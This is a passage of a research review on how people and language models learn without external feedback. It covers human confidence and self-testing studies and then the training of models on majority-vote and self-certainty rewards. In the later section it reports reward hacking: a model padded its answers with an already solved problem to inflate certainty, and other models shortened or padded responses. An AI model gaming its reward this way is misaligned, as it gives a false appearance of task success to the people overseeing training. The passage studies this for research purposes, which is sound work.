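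If people learn from their confidence, those who are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones should learn more. Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018), in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, tested this with 65 people who judged which of two circles contained more dots. In one session, they rated their confidence after each answer. In the other, a shape appeared before the dots. One shape meant the left circle would have more dots 75% of the time, another did the same for the right circle, and a third predicted nothing. Participants knew there were three such cues but had to work out which shape was which without feedback on their answers.

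Insight could help people learn what the cue means. Suppose a person is right about the dots 70% of the time. After the "left" cue, she will see more dots on the left in only about 60% of trials, because her mistakes hide part of the pattern. If she counts only the trials where she feels sure, and she is right on 90% of those, the figure rises to 70%. This doubles the difference from the 50% she would see after the neutral shape, which makes the pattern easier to detect.

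At the end, 35 participants correctly identified all three cues and 30 did not. The successful group had an average metacognitive efficiency (the ratio of meta-d′ to d′) of 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the others (p = .042). The relationship remained after Hainguerlot and colleagues controlled for memory, initial accuracy and signs of motivation (p = .020). The successful group also used what they had learned, answering correctly on 80% of trials when the cue was correct and 66% when it was misleading, while the others scored about 70% either way.

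However, metacognitive efficiency had almost no direct correlation with overall accuracy in the learning session (−0.02). It predicted later accuracy only after the researchers controlled for other differences between participants, including their initial accuracy. The study also compared people who already differed in insight. An experiment that improved some people's insight and then measured their learning would be stronger evidence that insight improves learning.

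People may use confidence even when they regularly receive feedback. In *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* (Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides, 2024), 23 people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. They could bet on each answer to double the points at stake, and they saw the result on a random half of the trials. The researchers made the motion harder to see over six blocks, but the participants' ability to detect it did not measurably fall, which suggests they had learned.

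After trials without feedback, participants were more likely to repeat their answer to the same motion if they had bet on it. They showed a similar pattern after seeing that they had won points. Balsdon and colleagues compared three models, which learned from feedback alone, from confidence only when feedback was missing, or from confidence on every trial. The last model fitted best. But the researchers had told participants to think about how many points they had probably won whenever the result was hidden, which may have encouraged them to use their confidence. Participants also received feedback on half of the trials, so their overall improvement isn't evidence that they could have improved using confidence alone.

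### Asking oneself the same question twice

A learner can also get information from her own answers by answering a question twice and averaging the two answers. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 471 people who guessed again immediately and 140 who waited. The table gives average squared errors.

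| Experiment | Second guess | First guess alone | Average of both | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | Immediate | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler | After three weeks | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues | Immediate | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues | After three weeks | 517 | 467 | 10% |

The second guesses were less accurate than the first in both experiments, yet averaging the two still helped. Averaging can help because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the true answer is 100 and a person guesses 110 and then 80, the average is 95, which is closer than either guess. If she guesses 110 and then 120, the average is 115, which is less accurate than her first guess.

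Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make people's second guesses more independent of their first. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half of the students then estimated the dates again. The rest had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and give a new estimate based on those reasons.

| First estimate averaged with | Reduction in error | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
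|---|---|---|
| Own repeated estimate | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Own estimate after considering reasons for error | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person's estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Considering reasons for error improved accuracy a little more than half as much as asking someone else did. It helped 36 of the 50 people who tried it and made 12 less accurate. The size of the benefit is disputed. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis questioned whether the method works, and Herzog and Hertwig (2013) restated the case for it.

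*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (Van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) confirmed in much larger samples that adding another person's guess improves accuracy more than adding a second guess from the same person. It analysed almost 1.2 million guesses from competitions at Dutch casinos, where visitors estimated how many objects were in a large container. Averaging five or ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging single guesses from two people.

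Their explanation divides each error into a bias that everyone shares, a personal bias that affects all of one person's guesses, and random noise that differs from guess to guess. If personal bias has variance τ² and noise has variance σ², the expected squared error, leaving out the shared bias, is

- τ² + σ²/t for the average of t guesses by one person
- (τ² + σ²)/n for the average of one guess each from n people

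Repeated guesses by one person reduce only the noise. In the casino data, the variance of personal bias was about twice that of noise. Setting τ² to 2 and σ² to 1 gives these values:

| Guesses averaged | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One guess | 3.0 |
| Two by the same person | 2.5 |
| Ten by the same person | 2.1 |
| Unlimited guesses by the same person | 2.0 |
| One each from two people | 1.5 |
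| One each from ten people | 0.3 |

It takes 1 + σ²/τ² people, or 1.5 here, to match unlimited guesses by one person. A majority vote over a language model's own samples has a similar limit. Even a large crowd can't remove a bias that everyone shares. In the 2015 competition, the geometric mean of all the guesses was 86% too high.

Waiting between guesses makes a person's errors less similar. In the casino data, the correlation between a visitor's first two guesses fell from more than 0.8 when the visitor entered them together to about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart, and the benefit of averaging rose from about 17% to 30%. However, visitors chose when to guess again and could talk to others in the meantime. In the experiment by Steegen and colleagues, waiting three weeks did not measurably increase how much averaging improved on the first guess.

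Practice can also remove the benefit of averaging one's own guesses. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, asked people to estimate the number of asterisks on a screen. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate, but averaging their own guesses no longer helped because the guesses varied too little. Averaging guesses from different people still helped. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a skilled person doesn't need a second opinion.

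### New evidence or earlier beliefs

Confidence accompanied better performance in the experiment with striped patches, but in the experiment with covered scratch cards it rose without any improvement in performance. This may be because each patch gave participants new evidence, and confidence could help them learn which features of an image made its tilt clear. A symbol's appearance contains no information about its value, so while the cards were covered, participants could only reuse what they already believed. If this explanation is right, confidence helps people learn from new evidence, but mainly strengthens their existing beliefs when there is none.

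No study has tested this directly. The two experiments also differed in the skill involved, the amount of practice and the way they measured improvement. A direct test would give people one task without feedback, randomly assign them to see either new examples or the same few repeatedly, and compare how much their accuracy and confidence changed.

The averaging experiments show that people can sometimes improve an answer without new evidence, by cancelling noise or by using knowledge they overlooked the first time. Both kinds of improvement eventually run out. A better average also doesn't necessarily mean that a person has learned anything, since she may keep making the same errors in her next guesses.

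People who misinterpret new examples won't necessarily learn from them. Someone who thinks that all woolly animals are sheep will classify a woolly goat as a sheep, and each new woolly goat may strengthen her belief. Bröker, Love and Dayan (2022), in *When unsupervised training benefits category learning*, recreated this problem with artificial categories. Less obvious features defined the categories, but a conspicuous, irrelevant feature often pointed to the right one. The researchers gave feedback at first and then withdrew it. They predicted that people who had already noticed the relevant features would continue to improve, while those still relying on the conspicuous one would get worse.

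The results were consistent with these opposite effects. This is the closest evidence on when people learn and when they strengthen a mistake, although it concerns the learner's starting beliefs rather than the amount of new evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign people to learn quickly or slowly before feedback stopped, so other differences between fast and slow learners may have contributed to the results.

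A later review, *Demystifying unsupervised learning* (Bröker, Holt and colleagues), uses the same idea to explain why studies of learning without feedback have had mixed results. It argues that people reinforce their own predictions, which helps if the predictions fit the task and hurts if they don't. The timing of feedback matters for the same reason. According to the Max Planck Society's *Learning without feedback*, removing feedback early in motor learning can worsen performance, while removing it once the learner's predictions are more accurate can maintain or improve it.

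## Experiments on practice, self-testing and self-criticism in people

People learning alone can act on how confident they feel, but they can also test their memory, look for faults in their reasoning, or watch someone more skilled. Researchers have tested whether these activities bring people's self-assessment closer to their performance.

### A little experience

Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, tracked people's confidence as they learned something new. In four of their six studies, participants learned to make judgements from several uncertain clues, for example by diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. Dunning adds in an essay on this research that participants received feedback, so they were practising with an external check.

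At first, participants' diagnoses were 55% accurate and they estimated their accuracy at 50%, according to Annie Duke's account in *BAD NEWS IN THE EVENT OF A ZOMBIE APOCALYPSE*. After only a few cases, their confidence rose far above their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". Confidence then levelled off while accuracy slowly improved, and later began to rise again. Sanchez and Dunning attributed the bubble to faulty theories participants formed from their first few cases.

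A calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose each patient's record lists eight symptoms, all unrelated to the disease and each present or absent at random. Each symptom has a 1 in 8 chance of matching the diagnosis in all of the first three cases, and the chance that at least one of the eight does so is 66%. The chance that at least one matches in all of the first ten cases is less than 1%. A learner who looks for a pattern after three cases will probably find a false one, and accurate feedback does not prevent this, because the false theory fits all the feedback she has had so far.

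The other two studies looked at financial literacy. Respondents' ratings of their own knowledge rose sharply with age among young adults and then levelled off until late adulthood, while actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily with age. Younger and older respondents grew up at different times, which may explain part of this pattern.

Brief study can have a similar effect. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) had 86 students diagnose illnesses from symptoms that appeared in three stages. Some students had a sheet listing diseases and their symptoms throughout the task, some studied it for five minutes beforehand, and the rest never saw it. In a second set of cases, students could choose whether to see each further stage. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points, averaged over the three stages.

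| Access to the sheet | Overconfidence, first set | Overconfidence, second set | Asked for more symptoms after stage one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 19 | 60% |
| Five minutes beforehand | 33 | 31 | 42% |
| Throughout | 6 | 12 | 60% |

The students who had studied the sheet for five minutes were the most overconfident and the least likely to ask for more information. In the first set, their accuracy was about nine points lower than that of students who never saw the sheet, and these extra mistakes accounted for more than half of their additional overconfidence. In the second set, accuracy did not measurably differ between the groups, so higher confidence is the more likely explanation. The students who kept the sheet could look things up during the task, so their results don't show that longer study would have reduced overconfidence.

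### Watching without trying

*Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments, with 2,225 participants in total, on watching others before attempting a skill. In the first, 1,003 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to pull a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes at the first attempt. Those who had watched a video of the trick 20 times gave an average rating of 3.9, compared with 3.1 for those who had watched it once, a difference of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Spending the same extra time on written instructions or waiting had no significant effect on the ratings.

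Three more experiments compared predictions with real attempts. In each cell, the first figure is for people who watched a skilled performance once and the second is for people who watched it 20 times.

| Task | People | Predicted score | Actual score | Effect of watching on predictions (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart throw (0 to 100 points) | 193 | 34.2, 43.6 | 26.8, 21.2 | 0.39 |
| Moonwalk, rated by strangers (1 to 10) | 100 | 3.2, 4.5 | 3.6, 3.3 | 0.66 |
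| Tracing game with reversed controls (0 to 100%) | 270 | 56.4, 67.8 | 48.1, 49.2 | 0.57 |

Watching raised people's predictions but did not measurably improve their performance. Experiments of this size can miss small gains, especially when each person throws only one dart, but in all three tasks the gains people expected were too large to fit the data easily. In the dart experiment, 20 viewings raised predictions by about 9 points, while the 95% confidence interval for the real effect ran from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 5.

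Kardas and O'Brien's explanation is that viewers learn which steps to take but not how those steps feel. When they cropped the performer's movements out of the tablecloth video, watching it 20 times no longer made people feel they had learned significantly more than watching it once.

In the last experiment, museum visitors watched someone juggle bowling pins 20 times and rated how much they had learned. They then spent a minute holding the pins without juggling them, writing an explanation of the technique, or reading the pins' weight and measurements. Holding the pins lowered the average rating from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7 (d = 0.89). Writing an explanation had almost no effect (d = 0.06), and the effect of reading the measurements was not significant (d = 0.27).

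Nobody in this experiment had to juggle, so Kardas and O'Brien could not check whether the lower ratings were more accurate. The moonwalk experiment gives more direct evidence that trying a skill corrects people's expectations. After their attempt, 58% of those who had watched 20 times thought they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32% of those who had watched once. In follow-up work by Wald (2020), repeated watching also made people judge someone else's failed attempt more harshly, but less so once they had tried the skill themselves.

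### Testing one's own memory

Rereading notes is similar to watching a juggler, because the student sees the right answers without having to produce them. To produce them, she has to close the book and write down what she remembers.

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, compared reading with recall in 180 students. Each student had four periods to learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters. In some periods they read the passage, and in others they wrote down everything they could remember, without feedback. They then rated from 1 to 7 how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half took a final test after five minutes and the other half after a week.

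| Learning periods | Times read | Rating of future memory | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three reading, one recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One reading, three recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read the passage were the most confident that they would remember it a week later, but they remembered the least. Their confidence ratings were 0.61 standard deviations higher than those of the students who had three recall periods, while their recall after a week was 1.26 standard deviations lower. They did best on the five-minute test, however, so their confidence would have been reasonable for a test later that day. They wrongly assumed that the passage would stay as familiar as it was when they rated their confidence.

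The rating scale had no percentages, so it can't show how overconfident each group was, only how the groups compare. The students who only read gave higher ratings than those who tested themselves three times, but recalled 21 percentage points less. Under any straight-line conversion of ratings into percentages, predicted recall minus actual recall was therefore at least 21 points higher for the students who only read. The students who tested themselves may even have been underconfident.

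Recall periods lasted ten minutes and reading periods five, so the students who tested themselves most also spent the most time on the passage. Roediger and Karpicke's other experiment avoided this problem by having 120 students spend equal seven-minute periods either reading a passage a second time or recalling it. After five minutes, they remembered 81% of a passage they had reread and 75% of one they had recalled. After a week, the figures were 42% and 56% (d = 0.83).

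### Why recall is more informative than fluency

Fluency, the ease with which a person reads or recognises something, can be misleading because it depends on much besides memory. *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions?* (Karlos, Martín-Luengo and Albuquerque, 2018) discusses a well-known example in which people expect to remember words in large print better, even though print size makes little difference to memory. Rereading a page also makes it more fluent, but part of that ease disappears once the page is gone. Trying to recall the material without the page requires the same thing as the final test.

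The timing of the attempt matters too. Psychologists study this with *judgments of learning*, which are predictions of whether one will later remember a particular item. A student learning word pairs such as "artist – baker" can make her prediction immediately after seeing the pair, or some minutes later when she sees only "artist". Delayed predictions are substantially better at separating the pairs she will remember from those she will forget. A 2011 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Tauber found that this benefit holds across many materials and experimental designs.

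A made-up example shows why a delay helps. Right after studying a list of pairs, a student can recall all of them. If she predicts that she will remember whatever she can recall now, she makes the same prediction for every pair, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Ten minutes later, she might recall 90% of the pairs that she will remember tomorrow and 20% of those that she will forget. The same rule now has an AUROC of 0.85. Her predictions improve only because the test has become hard enough to separate strong memories from weak ones.

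Part of the improvement may occur because recalling a word to make a delayed prediction strengthens the memory, which makes an optimistic prediction come true. Researchers still debate how much delayed predictions affect what people remember. Immediate predictions can also change memory, according to the meta-analysis *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* Such effects make self-assessment harder to measure.

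Better discrimination does not guarantee better calibration. When people study and take a test on the same material several times, their predictions often fall below their actual recall, a pattern known as underconfidence with practice. Suppose a student recalls 50% of a list in the first round and 75% in the second, while her prediction rises from 60% to 65%. She goes from ten points of overconfidence to ten points of underconfidence because her recall improved more than her prediction rose. An exercise that lowers her confidence at that stage could make her calibration worse.

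Self-testing is also better at revealing gaps than mistakes. The student from the first section will notice if she cannot remember the rule for dividing an inequality by a negative number. But if she remembers the wrong rule, she will feel that she has succeeded, and without an answer key she needs some other reason to doubt the rule.

### Looking for reasons to doubt an answer

People become overconfident partly because they pay more attention to reasons they might be right than to reasons they might be wrong. Deliberately concentrating on the reasons against an answer can reduce this overconfidence. *Thinking without knowing* (Stone, Parker and colleagues, 2023) summarises the classic evidence, which comes from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980).

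A reduction in overconfidence could mean two things. Suppose someone answers 60% of questions correctly, with 80% confidence in her right answers and 75% in her wrong ones. Her average confidence is 78%, so she is overconfident by 18 points. The table shows two ways listing counterarguments could reduce her overconfidence to 7 points.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Overconfidence |
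|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 75% | 18 points |
| After general doubt | 69% | 64% | 7 points |
| After well-aimed doubt | 75% | 55% | 7 points |

General doubt improves people's calibration but doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong. Doubt helps with this when they lower their confidence most on answers that face good objections. In Herzog and Hertwig's experiment on historical dates, people who considered why their first estimates might be wrong gained more accuracy from averaging their two estimates. This suggests that self-criticism can sometimes bring out useful knowledge as well as doubt.

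Self-criticism depends on knowledge the person already has. A student with a faulty rule for inequalities can discover the problem by trying the rule with actual numbers, if she thinks to. If it never occurs to her that the rule might be wrong, she may check her arithmetic, find no mistakes, and become more confident. Language models that critique their own answers can face a similar difficulty.

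Explaining something is a less direct form of self-criticism. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people often believe they understand how things work until they try to explain them, an effect known as the *illusion of explanatory depth*. For example, someone may feel she understands a door lock, then discover halfway through explaining it that she does not know what the key moves.

Kardas and O'Brien used written explanations in their juggling experiment because of this finding, but the explanations barely changed people's ratings. The two results are compatible if explaining mainly exposes gaps in knowledge that can be put into words. A viewer can describe a juggler's movements correctly and still be unable to juggle. Holding the pins gave people information about weight and grip, which is closer to what makes juggling hard. Participants also had only a minute to write, and their average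 rating of their juggling ability was already 1.7 out of 7, so it had little room to fall. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using explanations to correct people's beliefs about what they understand.

### Feedback from someone with the answers

If self-assessment is inaccurate because people lack an answer key, outside feedback should correct it. The chess players described earlier were still overconfident after years of public ratings, but a player cannot learn from a rating which of her judgements were wrong. Several experiments have tried more specific feedback.

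Stone and colleagues asked 115 students how to play various blackjack hands and how sure they were of each answer. On average, the students were 78% confident and 63% correct. About half of them then received a graph showing how often they had been right at each level of confidence. An experimenter spent about a minute explaining the graph and suggesting improvements, usually lower confidence ratings. On a second questionnaire, these students' average confidence fell from 78% to 72%, and the feedback had no significant effect on accuracy. If their accuracy stayed at about 63%, the feedback removed roughly six of their 15 points of overconfidence.

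The other students received a chart of blackjack odds that looked helpful but was hard to use, and their confidence hardly changed (78% and 79%). Stone and colleagues had designed the chart to make these students more confident, so they were not an untreated control group. Since 51 of the 59 students who received the graph were overconfident, telling everyone to be less confident might have worked about as well. Stone and colleagues did not report whether the feedback made anyone better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

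Lower confidence did affect how the students played. Those who had seen their own graphs placed smaller bets and used hints more, although both differences were significant only on one-sided tests. Students who looked at hints more often also tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.43. Reducing overconfidence may therefore help people learn indirectly, by making them more willing to seek outside information.

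Medical residents benefited less from finding out the right answers. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), 69 residents diagnosed 12 difficult written cases. Half, chosen at random, saw the correct diagnosis after each case. The researchers converted confidence and accuracy to a scale from 0 to 1 to calculate overconfidence and error.

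| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Overconfidence | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Average error in confidence per case | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Confidence when right (1 to 9) | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Confidence when wrong (1 to 9) | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Feedback had no significant effect on overconfidence or on the error per case, although a trial with 69 people could easily miss a modest effect. In an unplanned analysis, Kuhn and colleagues found that feedback made residents more underconfident on the cases they had diagnosed correctly (p = .013). They suggest that seeing their own mistakes made residents more cautious about every case.

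Even a perfectly calibrated resident can look underconfident on the cases she gets right. If she is 70% sure of each of ten diagnoses and right about seven, her confidence matches her accuracy, yet she will look underconfident on all seven. Comparing confidence in right and wrong diagnoses is more useful. Without feedback, residents were 1.2 scale points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With feedback, the difference was only 0.8 points. Kuhn and colleagues did not test whether this change could be due to chance. If it is real, feedback made the residents slightly worse at knowing which diagnoses to doubt.

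An earlier experiment found that the same type of feedback improved physicians' calibration on easy cases. Kuhn and colleagues point out that those physicians may simply have learned that they were usually right and started giving high ratings. That would improve their calibration while the cases stayed easy, but it would not make them better at recognising hard ones.

In *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy*, Ernst, Prinz-Weiß and colleagues (2025) gave 154 student teachers six questions on the Pythagorean theorem and then told them a score that was either correct or up to three points too high or too low. Before a second set of six questions, participants with inflated scores were more confident about how many they would solve than participants with deflated scores. But the false scores did not measurably affect how closely participants'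 confidence in each answer matched its correctness.

People may therefore use different information for the two judgements. Before a test, they can rely on little except earlier results. Once they have worked on a question, they also know how the work went, which a total score does not show. This would explain why false praise did so little damage to their confidence in individual answers, and it suggests that a true total score might not improve it much either. The experiment cannot show whether a true score would help, because every participant received a score of some kind.

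Ernst and colleagues also asked 26 people to think aloud during the same procedure. Those who had received inflated scores expressed more positive feelings and relied less on their knowledge when they assessed their answers. In *Computer Self-Efficacy and Reactions to Feedback*, Porto-Bellini, Serpa and Pereira (2025) gave 54 business students positive, negative or neutral comments between two computer tasks, and found little sign that the tone mattered. They concluded that praise or criticism may not help overconfident students, who might adjust with experience.

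None of these experiments tested whether better self-assessment transfers to a different kind of task. The second tests covered the same topics as the first, blackjack in one study and the Pythagorean theorem in the study of student teachers. Transfer could even be harmful, because a student who learns from blackjack to lower her confidence by six points would judge herself less accurately if she did the same on a task where she already underestimates herself.

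### Better performance and better self-assessment

Teachers also use self-assessment to improve students' work. *The effect of self-assessment on academic performance and the role of explicitness* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined 26 studies of this in higher education and measured the effect with g, which is similar to d. For each effect, the last column shows the share of students without self-assessment who would score below the average student with it, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

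| Type of self-assessment | Effect on performance (g) | Share of comparison students below the average |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback from others | 0.213 | 58% |
| All studies | 0.455 | 68% |
| With feedback from others | 0.664 | 75% |

Students who assessed themselves without outside feedback improved slightly, while programmes that included feedback had about three times the effect. Teachers' comments would probably have helped even without self-assessment, so the larger figure does not measure the benefit of self-assessment alone. The smaller figure comes closer, but those students may still have used criteria a teacher supplied. Six of the 26 studies had no control group and only compared scores before and after, so some of the average effect may be ordinary learning.

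Yan and colleagues measured how well students performed, not whether they became better judges of their own work. Ernst and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that comes closer to this question, which found that self-assessments were more strongly related to knowledge test scores in courses that included outside feedback.

Better performance can reduce overconfidence without improving self-knowledge, as in the earlier comparison of more and less accurate language models. Research by Han and Dunning, described in the Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game*, found that experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident than non-experts on average. The difference could be explained by the experts getting more answers right.

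A school experiment measured performance and self-assessment separately. Kolovelonis and Syrmpas (2026), in *Students' Inhibition, Cognitive Flexibility, and Performance Calibration*, compared ways of teaching 147 fifth- and sixth-graders to pass a football. In one group, pupils checked their own technique against criteria on a task sheet. Two other groups had more conventional lessons, and a control group learned about the ancient Olympic Games in a classroom. Before and after the 45-minute lesson, each pupil predicted how many of ten passes would go between two cones, then attempted them.

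The pupils who checked themselves passed better after the lesson than before it, but neither their performance nor the accuracy of their predictions differed significantly from the other groups'. A single lesson may be too short to change either. Each teaching method was also used in only one school, so differences between schools could have hidden a benefit or created a false one.

Kolovelonis and Syrmpas mention an earlier finding that pupils who received more accurate feedback, from themselves or from a classmate, performed better than those who received less accurate feedback. Accurate self-checking may have helped them improve. Pupils who already understood the skill may also have been better at both performing and judging it, as Kruger and Dunning's account would predict. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to improve some pupils' judgement without teaching them the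 skill, then see whether those pupils learned faster.

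## Training language models on their own agreement or confidence

Researchers can train two copies of a language model from identical parameters, rewarding one for answers that match an answer key and the other for answers that agree with each other, and then compare the results. They can't do this with a human student, who can't be taught twice from the same starting point. Most of these experiments use math problems, whose answers are easy to compare.

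### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo and colleagues called their majority-vote method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because they trained each model on the test questions, without the answers. Each updated model generates the next votes, so the majority answers used as labels can change during training.

They trained on each test separately, making ten passes through the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 80 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard American competition. The other tests were AMC, an easier competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives pass@1 before and after training.

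| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 35.6%, 68.1% | 46.7%, 83.4% | 29.1%, 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9%, 24.0% | 32.6%, 59.3% | 55.8%, 83.2% | 33.2%, 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6%, 10.0% | 23.3%, 32.3% | 48.6%, 63.7% | 30.8%, 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9%, 46.7% | 57.8%, 69.1% | 82.3%, 89.3% | 48.1%, 53.0% |

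The gains were large in mathematics and small in science. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also raised its scores on the others, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

Single answers from the trained models were also more accurate than the original models' majority votes. He and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per question from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the majority vote was right on 50.8% of the questions. After training, 68.1% of single answers were right. They say the test was AIME 2024, but it was probably AMC, because the trained score is identical to the AMC figure in the table.

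On AIME 2024, the majority-vote label was right on only 37% of questions at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those the answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the label was wrong, any different wrong answer still correctly got a reward of 0, and the model's wrong answers were widely scattered. If the rewards were all correct on the 37% of questions with right labels, about 87% must have been correct on the rest.

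This figure overstates the quality of the signal. The model answered only about 13% of AIME questions correctly, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would also have been about 87% accurate, but it would have taught the model nothing. When a question's label is wrong, few rewards are incorrect, but these include every reward of 1, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. Lucky hits limit the damage from wrong labels, but they can't explain why the model improved.

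Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest problems and 36% of those of middle difficulty. If mathematical knowledge were its only limitation, it should have done best on the easiest. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, near the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71% were right. The model had probably often rambled or failed to finish, and voting corrected this because solutions that end in a clear answer are more likely to agree.

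### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards don't require a vote. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor that uses self-certainty, the distance of the model's token probabilities from an even spread. For each problem, the model writes seven solutions, and the program calculates

(self-certainty of the solution − average for the seven) ÷ standard deviation for the seven

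Training then makes solutions with positive values more likely and ones with negative values less likely. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 7,500 MATH problems and compared it with copies trained on rewards based on known correct answers and on majority votes. They tested the models on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500), writing programs (LiveCodeBench), and predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O).

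| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Gold | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Majority voting nearly matched gold rewards in mathematics, and self-certainty was a few points behind. Self-certainty led on both programming tests, although none of these copies had trained on programming. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty encourages the model to explain its reasoning before it writes code, because this reward covers the whole solution rather than just the final answer.

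The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved even more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. But it initially produced repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts, so most of this gain came from learning to respond properly. The same problem affects some results for entropy minimisation, which rewards a model for concentrating its probability on a few possible next tokens. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains on mathematics and science tests for several model families, with especially large gains for Qwen2.5-Math models that had scored near zero because they did not follow instructions.

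The model can also learn to raise its confidence score without solving the problem. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to calculate self-certainty, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer, because easy text raises the average certainty of the whole response. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model did not learn this trick when it calculated its own self-certainty during training, but those runs were short.

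### What happens when training continues

He and colleagues ran much longer comparisons. They trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, one with rewards based on majority votes and the other with rewards based on the answer key. They tested both on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging accuracy over 32 answers per question. At first, the copy trained on votes matched or beat the other on all three tests. Later, its majority-vote reward kept rising, but its test accuracy and the share of its rewards that agreed with the answer key both fell.

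They then varied four training settings for each of five self-generated rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Majority-vote training collapsed sooner when more answers were sampled per question. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

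A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. This was a weak test of such penalties, because the penalty's strength, β, was only 0.005. By the formula given earlier, the best trade-off between reward and penalty would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^200, so the model could still become practically certain of that answer. A much stronger penalty might prevent collapse, but it would also limit what the model could learn.

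The five rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Product of token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Low entropy of next-token probabilities | Text became repetitive |
| Average log-probability of the written tokens | Text became repetitive |

The formulas explain the last three failures. If each token has a probability of 0.9, their product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.005 for fifty, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but rewards padding. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 tokens of a repeated phrase with almost no entropy halves the average. Majority voting avoids both problems because only the final answer counts. Self-certainty was unusually stable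 across settings, but models trained on it improved less.

He and colleagues attribute the collapse to sharpening, but sharpening alone can't explain it. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 35% of questions. If training sharpened the answers to each question separately, every sample would eventually match the majority answer to its question and receive a reward of 1, and 35% of those rewards would be correct. In some of their runs, reward accuracy fell below 1%, so the majority answer must have become wrong on nearly all the questions where it had been right. Training on some questions must therefore have changed the answers to others. For instance, a model that learns to give the same answer to every question will always match the majority and receive the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly describes self-rewarding models getting stuck on trivial solutions.

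### From one problem to thousands

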